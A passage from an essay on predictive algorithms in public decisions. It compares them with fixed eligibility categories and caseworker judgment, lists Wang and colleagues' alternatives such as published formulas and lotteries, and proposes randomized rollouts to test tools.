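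The alternative to an algorithm is sometimes a set of fixed categories rather than a person's judgment. Many social programs, for example, give priority to veterans or to families below a certain income. Johnson and Zhang (2022), in *What is the Bureaucratic Counterfactual?*, argue that researchers have neglected the costs of such categories and the potential of algorithms to reduce inequality. Interest groups can lobby for their own category, and agencies seldom test whether the categories serve the program's goals. A workshop paper, *A Baseline that Matters*, proposes using these categories as the benchmark for new algorithms.

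Wang and colleagues partly anticipate the reply. They concede that a flawed system may be legitimate if every alternative, including making no such decision at all, would leave its flaws in place or cause other serious harm. But they think there are often better options:

- An agency can use a simple published formula, which is often about as accurate as a complex model and easier to challenge.
- A college or research funder can set a minimum standard and choose by lottery among those who meet it, which Wang and colleagues consider less suitable for bail.
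- A government can make the benefit less scarce, or help defendants get to court instead of predicting who won't appear.

The reply is right that a list of flaws can't settle the matter, since a judge or a fixed category might have the same ones. But that is no reason for developers to skip the comparison. An agency that wants to replace its caseworkers' judgment or its categories can introduce the tool in some randomly chosen offices and compare outcomes for the people served there with outcomes for those served elsewhere.
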